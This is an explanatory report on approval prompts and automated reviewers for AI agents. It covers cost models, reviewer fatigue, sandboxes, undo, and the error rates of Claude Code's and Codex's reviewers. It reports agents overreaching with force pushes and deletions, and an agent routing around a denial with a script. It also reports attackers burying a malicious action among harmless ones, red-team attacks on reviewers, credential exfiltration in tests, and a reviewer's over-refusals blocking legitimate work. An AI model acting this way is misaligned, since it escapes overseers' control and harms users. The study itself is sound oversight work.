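In the invoice example, the reviewer wants the agent to send a different file, so neither approving nor simply denying the request is quite right. Four of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that allow this. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plans.

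The most common extra option in current products is to remember an approval, which lets the agent do more without asking each time someone uses it. An edit option would instead let the reviewer correct a bad request without stopping the task. That could make people more willing to object, but none of these studies measured whether reviewers catch a larger share of bad requests when they can edit them. If the reviewer replaces `report.csv` with another file, the prompt also has to show where that file came from.

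## How often should an agent ask, and about which actions?

Even a good prompt takes the reviewer's time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that time. That depends on how likely the action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be and how often the reviewer would stop it.

### When asking pays

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cost *L*. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer denies a harmful action with probability *h* (the catch rate), so the expected loss from harm falls to *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. But the prompt takes time worth *t*. The reviewer also denies a harmless action with probability *f* (the wrongful denial rate), which costs *B*. Asking is better than going ahead when

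p × h × L > t + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the harm that asking prevents, on average, and the right side is what asking costs.

For example, suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and would do $10,000 of damage. Answering a prompt takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, or $0.50, and the person never denies a harmless action. Anthropic reported that its testers had a catch rate of 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At 17 percent, each prompt prevents $1.70 of harm on average, more than three times its cost. At 5 percent, it prevents $0.50 and only breaks even.

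Wrongful denials make the second case worse. If the reviewer denies 3 percent of harmless actions and each denial wastes ten minutes ($10), these denials add about $0.30 to the average cost of a prompt. A reviewer who catches 5 percent of harmful actions is then no longer worth asking.

The idea of weighing an interruption against its expected benefit long predates AI agents. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and how bad a wrong guess would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. Doctors face a similar choice when a test is imperfect. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived for this choice. The doctor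 should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between.

Blocking an action without asking anyone is the agent equivalent of treating without testing. It prevents all the harm but costs *B* whenever the action was harmless. The table shows which choice is cheapest in the example if *B* is $10 and the reviewer never blocks a harmless action.

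| Reviewer's catch rate | Let the action run if harm is rarer than | Block it if harm is more common than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 17% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 870 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The agent should ask when an action falls between the two thresholds. This range is wide for a good reviewer and disappears for one who catches 5 percent of harmful actions. With such a reviewer, the company would do better to decide in advance whether to allow or block the action.

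The hardest number to estimate is *p*, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might disagree by more or less than this, but a company would still have to decide whose judgement to use.

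### The hidden cost of one more prompt

The rule so far treats each prompt separately. If an extra prompt makes the reviewer less careful with later ones, it has another cost:

hidden cost = drop in h × total of p × L over the later prompts

Suppose 50 more prompts follow, each about an action with an expected loss of $10, as in the example. If the catch rate falls linearly from 17 to 5 percent over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. One extra prompt at the start then lets through another $1.20 of expected harm later. That cancels its net benefit, since it prevented $1.70 of expected harm and took $0.50 of time. If the extra prompt is about an action that is almost certainly harmless, it still costs $1.70 in time and later harm but prevents almost nothing.

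This calculation assumes that the prompts caused the fall, which Anthropic's data can't establish. The harm could also be much larger if the extra prompts lead people to turn prompts off altogether, as happened in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Turan simulated a whole session using the same 125 actions, about two thirds of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the system asked a simulated reviewer about any that scored above a threshold. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for a certain number of prompts, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20 percent.

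When the reviewer could handle 25 prompts before tiring, the safest policy was to ask about 64 percent of actions, which let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones. Asking about everything let through 57 percent. When the reviewer could handle 50 prompts, the safest policy was to ask about 72 percent of actions, which let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 percent when asking about everything. Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no one has yet measured how quickly they do. The best share to ask about would also be much lower in ordinary use, where fewer actions are dangerous.

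An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that requested approval for 88 percent of routine actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that requested approval for 26 percent kept blocking it until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

Prompts also delay each other when one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that need a missing detail, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. Each agent can search for the answer, ask the person or work on other parts of its task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Wang and colleagues found that no ranking based on each agent's own situation gives the best order for answering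 questions, because the right choice depends on everything else in the queue. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delayed each other had a modelled cost 18 to 31 percent lower on average than three common rules for when to ask.

The model covers requests for information, not approvals, and it assumes the person's answers are always right. In the model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while the work continues. This probably applies to approvals too. If an agent already knows the amount and recipient of a payment it will make in an hour, it could ask for approval now and continue its other work.

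### Placing checks in a long task

Some mistakes do no lasting damage but waste time, because the agent builds on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put checks in a long task to minimize the time a person spends getting a correct result.

In an initial study, eight people used agents to do tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result was wrong, they usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. More frequent checks leave fewer steps to search and redo, but each check takes time.

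Suppose the person has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the next check is after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

*C* is the time the check takes, and *V* is the lowest expected time to finish from a given step. The sum covers each step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*, where the first error could be. If the error is at step *m*, the person spends *D* looking through the steps up to it and *F* explaining the correction, the agent spends *R* redoing steps *m* to *j*, and the remaining time is counted from the last correct step. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of no error is *q* raised to the number of steps since the last check. There is always a check at the end, so a program can work backwards from there to find the best place for each earlier check.

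The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, that one error spoils all the steps after it, and that people search for errors from the last confirmed step onwards. It also assumes that people notice every error, but in 5 of the 40 tasks in the first study, people missed an error or could not find where it began.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

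The checks cut task time by about 29 percent when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2 percent when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. The trial probably overstates the average saving, because six of the seven tasks each person did contained an error. At the success rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of tasks would have had no error, and extra checks only slow those down. The trial also didn't compare the model with a simple rule such as checking every four steps.

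Early checks save the most, so it makes sense to review the agent's plan before it starts. Claude Code users already reject many of the plans they see.

For approvals, the model's main limitation is that it minimises time rather than harm. It treats a payment to the wrong person as something the agent can redo in a few seconds. In a 16-step task, the model placed checks at almost every step when each had a 70 percent chance of success or less, but only at the end when each had a 99 percent chance. That is sensible for editing images, but if one of those steps could delete a customer database, a 1 percent chance of error is a good reason to ask. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's success rate. These would have to come before the action, since a check after a deletion is too late, but the model could still place the other checks.

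### What happens when people set their own rules

A person can also set a rule in advance for a whole class of actions, such as spending money. Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules work this way.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 113 Americans who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including booking a ride to the airport and sending an invitation. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

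One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated triage: a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the person. People in the third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first, or never allowed the action. Five necessary actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

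| | Approve every action | Automated triage | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than when people were asked to approve every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automated triage, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time compared with approving every action. They might save time in longer use, since people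 write them only once.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10, so the rules settled few decisions. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. If they had approved these at the same rate as the group that saw every action, the rules and prompts together would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach, slightly more than that group did. The weaker protection therefore came almost entirely from how people answered the prompts.

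### Why did people approve so much?

"Ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what will come up. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" could have blocked something necessary, such as a ride to the airport. People had judged two examples from each category before writing their rules, and when they gave different answers to the two, they usually chose "ask". Mixed categories don't fully explain the preference for "ask", though, because 23 of the 35 people chose it for private information, where all the actions were overreach.

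It is harder to explain why this group approved more of what it saw. The 66.8 percent figure could be higher because people who strongly objected to a kind of action chose "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6 percent figure for blocking includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or choosing "ask" over "never" may have made them see the action as acceptable in principle. Yan's study did not collect people's reasons, so these are guesses.

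Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person may be glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight even if they didn't ask it to. Everyone in the standing-rules group who saw that request approved it, as did 88 percent of those asked to approve every action. Other approvals are more worrying. People in the standing-rules group saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

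The study found no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. The triage group saw ten prompts instead of 18, seven of them for overreach, but approved slightly more overreach than the group that saw all 18. The difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue.

Yan also did not assign everyone at random. After randomly assigning people to all three groups, Yan recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was too small, and these later recruits may have differed from the earlier ones. They did not cause the result, though, because standing rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving every action among the 94 people from the first stage.

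But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a particular group would end up that small less than one time in a thousand. Either the chances were unequal or more people dropped out of that group before finishing. If more dropped out, those who stayed may have been unusually willing to say yes. The day was also scripted, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk.

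Narrower standing rules can settle more decisions. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person, while still asking about new recipients.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using five factors to decide when to interrupt an agent: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, how much it costs, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, and whether the action is new in that setting. The first three mostly affect *L*, the size of the loss, and the last two mostly affect *p*, the chance of harm.

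Asking is worth much more when an action is hard to reverse. Suppose an agent edits a file, and restoring the old version would take $20 of someone's time. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and prompts catch 17 percent of harmful edits, each prompt prevents about a third of a cent of harm on average and costs 50 cents. Asking would be worthwhile only if at least one edit in seven was harmful. Losing a $10,000 payment that nobody can recover is 500 times as bad, so asking is worthwhile at a much lower chance of harm.

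The guide's rule that irreversible actions always warrant approval is too strict. An agent can't unsend a reply to a dinner invitation, but if the user asked for the reply, a mistake is unlikely and would do little damage.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system that sorts actions this way. Scientists use it with coding agents to run large computations on shared computers. By default, the agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder or submitting a computation. They ask about submissions even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

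The rule about the home folder shows why it matters how far an action's effects extend, as well as whether the action can be undone. Changing one line in a settings file is easy to undo, but the file might control what the agent can do without permission. A bad edit could remove the prompts that would have let the user stop later harm. A submitted computation also affects more than the user's files, because it uses computing time on machines that other people share.

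Thareja and colleagues' case studies show that the system works in practice. In one, an agent rebuilt some faulty software with the user's approval and got a failed reconstruction of black hole images running in under an hour. But they did not measure how many harmful requests users deny, so it is unclear whether users answer the remaining prompts more carefully.

The same sorting can determine how much detail a prompt shows. In the experiment on approving file transfers, people caught 31 percentage points more of the harmful actions with the ledger than with a short description, but they took 17 seconds longer and made more wrongful denials. If time costs $60 an hour and each wrongful denial costs $10, the ledger is worth using when *p* × *L* is more than about $2.80. That would include the $10,000 payment but not the file edit. Half of the actions in that experiment were harmful, so the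 real threshold is probably higher.

Any such system also has to put each action in the right class. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted 120 software tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and expected inputs. When Yan simulated a rule to block each kind of action, the rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those they should have allowed. Asking a person whenever the model's confidence was low reduced the misses only to 11 percent, because its confidence was high for most of its mistakes. The model also classified tools rather than individual uses of them, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database would fall in the same class if the agent used the same tool for both.

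## What can do the job of a prompt?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if someone reads it and denies the harmful request. A company can instead limit what the agent can do, make its actions reversible, or have a second model review them.

### Limits that work when nobody is watching

WhatsApp's forwarding limits work whether or not the sender stops to think, and the closest equivalent for an agent is a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to keep commands from changing files outside the project folder or connecting to unapproved internet addresses. Commands that stay within these limits need no approval. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use.

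The limits also apply to anything a command starts. If someone has edited the script that `npm test` runs, the script still can't change files outside the project or send data to an unapproved address. But it can delete the project's files, because the agent needs to be able to change them.

Credentials with narrow rights limit what an agent can do on other computers. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox. The agent uses a substitute credential, and a separate program checks each request, including which branch the agent is changing, before attaching the real one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open a folder in a mode that lets it read and write files but not delete them.

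A spending cap works in a similar way. Suppose an agent that pays invoices tries to send $10,000 to the wrong company. With a reviewer who catches 17 percent of harmful requests, the average loss is $8,300. If the agent's card has a daily limit of $500, the loss that day is at most $500, even if nobody reviews the payment. The limit would also block a genuine invoice for $2,000, so a person would have to pay that one. A cap on recipients would limit how many people could receive a mistaken email.

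Fixed limits are especially useful for people who can't judge a command. Anthropic argues in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that office workers shouldn't have to interpret shell commands. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. In Claude Code, a tired user can still approve a command that runs outside the sandbox.

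Limits also work when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running Claude Code with instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have had little reason to object, but a block on unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer.

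However, someone has to set the limits well. Cowork's approved addresses included Anthropic's own servers, and an outside report showed that the agent could send a user's files to someone else's account there. Anthropic now accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. Limits can also be too tight. Poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some blocked legitimate work, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox led people to turn the sandbox off.

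### Undoing an action instead of approving it

If an action is reversible, the user can judge it after seeing what it did. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent works as if the changes were real, but the user's files stay the same. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can go back if it notices a mistake. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

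The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Given a list of the changes, Claude Code reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the researchers did not test whether people would notice them.

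Wu and colleagues got worse results with a different language model as the agent. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of 102 tasks with hidden damage, and 35.3 percent of the 102 ended in harm. These tasks apparently had no final review by a person.

Undo can still be worth more than a prompt. Suppose a wrongly deleted folder costs $2,000 to recreate but only $20 to restore from a snapshot. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm immediately, 83 percent did. If the same share of users restore the folder, the average loss is about $357. A prompt that catches 17 percent of such deletions leaves an average loss of $1,660, and it also takes users' time when the deletion is harmless. The 83 percent figure is probably too high, though, because people can't report harm they never notice.

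A backup is safer somewhere the agent can't access. Many programmers rely on Git, which records versions of a project, but it doesn't track every file, and it stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent may be able to delete.

Sent messages are harder to reverse, but a program could hold an agent's emails for ten minutes so that the user can cancel them. This protects only users who check them within that time, so a cap on recipients is safer when the agent works overnight.

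### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Anthropic's documentation describes the order in which Claude Code handles each action in auto mode:

1. It applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. While auto mode is on, it ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with exceptions for certain protected files and for the first read outside the folder.
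3. It sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic explains that this keeps the agent from arguing for approval and keeps hidden instructions on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But if the agent cancels "job 123", the reviewer may not be able to tell where that number came from.

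The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags the action, the model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and its target. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. The user can forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But the reviewer can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a deny rule is safer.

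Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic calls these blocks hard denies, and they cover actions such as sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the agent is running with no one to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues. Actions that match an ask rule normally go to the user, whatever the reviewer would have decided.

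### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Quick check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from staff use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them overreach. At these rates, the quick check alone would block about nine harmful actions and 84 harmless ones. The full review would block about eight harmful actions and four harmless ones. The second look therefore lets through about one more harmful action but avoids about 80 wrongful denials.

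About two thirds of the actions that the full review blocked would be harmful, compared with 1 percent of all actions. A person who checked only the blocked actions would have a much better reason to pay attention, but would never see the two harmful actions that the reviewer missed.

The 17 percent figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to a force push.

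Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find attacks the reviewer missed. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the user's project, it missed 7 percent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 percent. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

### What the production comparison shows

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less informative than Anthropic's error rates. The sessions took place in May and June 2026, on accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as serious.

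The two percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 63 seriously harmful ones in each. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally safe. The system might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because those sessions run longer. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in either group.

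The scoring model could also make the same mistakes as the reviewer. If both treat a vague request as permission, the scoring model will count some of the harm the reviewer missed as harm the user asked for, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work or been better at giving instructions. The gap held at every level of severity, but all three problems could affect every level.

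In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data cover only Claude Code, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of their work. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, had recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

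### Tests with unclear instructions

Ji and colleagues, who are outside researchers, found much higher error rates when they tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the limits of the task unclear. It let through 81 percent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to project files. Of the actions that did reach it, the reviewer blocked 30 percent of those that went too far and 32 percent of the legitimate ones, so its discernment was about zero.

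In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent, on the same 128 tasks to find out why. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

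The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Overreach missed, before → after | Legitimate actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (24 overreach actions) | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex (84) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code (35) | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers had become better at telling the actions apart, not just stricter. Using stronger models did not have this effect. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code, and they fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to judge many actions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful denials rose from 23 to 134.

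The samples were small, and the reviewers were inconsistent. In three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be.

Even clear instructions don't help much if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on commands with hidden effects. They used other companies' models as the agent and reviewer, so they weren't testing the product Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks. When they replaced the reviewer's usual procedure with Caper, which runs the command in isolation and reports its effects, the figure fell to 6.9 percent.

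### What OpenAI and Google leave to the user

Codex relies on its sandbox first. In the internal OpenAI snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer checked them instead and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

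Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox and blocked 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach. Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer usually sees the results of the agent's earlier actions and can run its own read-only checks. Yang and colleagues found that seeing the results of earlier actions helps only when the instructions are clear. In their tests of several models under a common procedure, adding these results raised the miss rate from 58 to 62 percent with the original requests, but cut it from 9 to 2 percent when the requests stated the limits.

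After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Codex's requests to operate other apps on the user's computer go straight to the user.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, relied more on fixed rules and user confirmation in the version that Zhong and colleagues tested. It asked before writing to project files, blocked its built-in file tools from accessing other folders, and checked shell commands against about 75 default rules. Its sandbox was optional. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed user input an average of 2.2 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code with manual approval and 0.4 for Codex. It completed only 75 percent of the tasks, mostly because its rules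 blocked access outside the project.

### What a person can still add

People often know things about their intentions that they haven't written down, such as whose files the agent may delete. The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this knowledge is most useful when people state it before the agent starts. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action that exceeded those limits. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex.

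People might not write such precise limits themselves. In Yan's experiment, those who set their own rules mostly just chose "ask". An agent could instead propose the limits and have the user correct them. The user might then notice that "delete old files" should have been "delete my old files", but might also accept the proposal without reading it.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person. For *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. One engineer switches it off for work on production infrastructure and checks each action, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Two others want to approve messages to colleagues themselves. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, and even these satisfied users keep some decisions for themselves. But if a person approves everything out of habit,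 making them responsible does little more than settle who gets the blame.

A person may also catch mistakes that the agent and its reviewer share. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, and Claude Code used two models from the same family. If both misread a request the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. But Anthropic's testers caught only 5 percent of the dangerous commands that its reviewer missed. To catch more, people need information that the reviewer lacks, or more time to examine the action.

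Trębacz and colleagues also warn that automated review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because the model's requests may look harmless. A person who saw only those requests would have the same problem.

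## How can you tell whether an approval step changes outcomes?

The effect of an approval step is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

effect = outcome with the approval step − outcome without it

Counting denials doesn't show whether an approval step changes outcomes, because nobody can observe what happens to the same action both with and without the step. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer denies four of the ten. One of the four would have deleted a folder that the user could have restored from a backup in a minute. After another denial, the agent does the same damage with a script that needs no approval. The log shows four harmful actions denied, but the step prevented only two lasting losses. If the reviewer also denied a legitimate payment and the company paid a late fee as a result, that fee counts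 against the step.

An approval step can change outcomes even if the user never denies a request. For example, a user who expects the prompts to stop any mistakes may give the agent riskier work.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and effort it takes, and how well things recover afterwards, not just by whether there is an approval button.

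### Why the usual figures don't measure the effect

Companies can easily collect approval rates, the time people spend on each prompt, logs of completed reviews and users' opinions, but none of these measures the approval step's effect on outcomes. For example, an excellent reviewer and a useless one could both approve 97 percent of requests.

Time per prompt is hard to interpret because a person who takes a long time may be reading, confused or away from the desk. In the experiment on approving file transfers, people spent longer on the log than on the ledger but did not catch more harmful actions. A forced delay also raises the average time, even if nobody uses the delay to think.

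Users' opinions of a prompt can also be misleading. In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, the prompt that people found most helpful did not clearly help them. Users value feeling in control of an agent, but that feeling isn't evidence of whether they would stop a harmful action.

A log of completed reviews proves only that somebody pressed a button. Hospitals have learned how little that can mean.

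### The lesson of surgical checklists

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). The surgical team confirmed items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

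Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010.

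One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, argues this in *When checklists work and when they don't*. Hospitals in the United Kingdom also reported almost universal use after a mandate, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9 percent of cases. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which used trained observers at ten hospitals, also found that actual use fell short of reported use.

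Another explanation is that the checklist works only as part of a larger change. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argues in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist's main purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. Ontario did not require team training. The hospitals in the 2009 study each had a local leader and a full-time data collector, and the researchers helped train the staff.

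Gawande also argues that the Ontario study was too small and measured results too early. It was too small to reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which would take about 294,000 procedures in each period. Ontario had fewer than 110,000. But the study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, because its 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of about 20 percent in the odds of death to an increase of 3 percent.

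The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and Urbach and colleagues note that staff may perform better when they know they are being studied. Studies that find improvements are also more likely to be published. Later results vary. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. But *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths fell by 36.6 percent in Scotland, where the checklist was part of a national safety programme. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so the checklist or the wider programme is a likely cause.

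Comparing operations with complete and incomplete checklists would not establish whether checklists prevent deaths. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were completed. Staff may have skipped items when a patient was already in danger and more likely to die anyway. Comparing careful approvals with hasty ones has the same problem, because people may take more care with requests that look risky.

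A company that requires approvals needs to know the overall effect of the requirement, including all the times people click through without paying attention, and experiments with attentive volunteers can't measure that.

### Planting test actions

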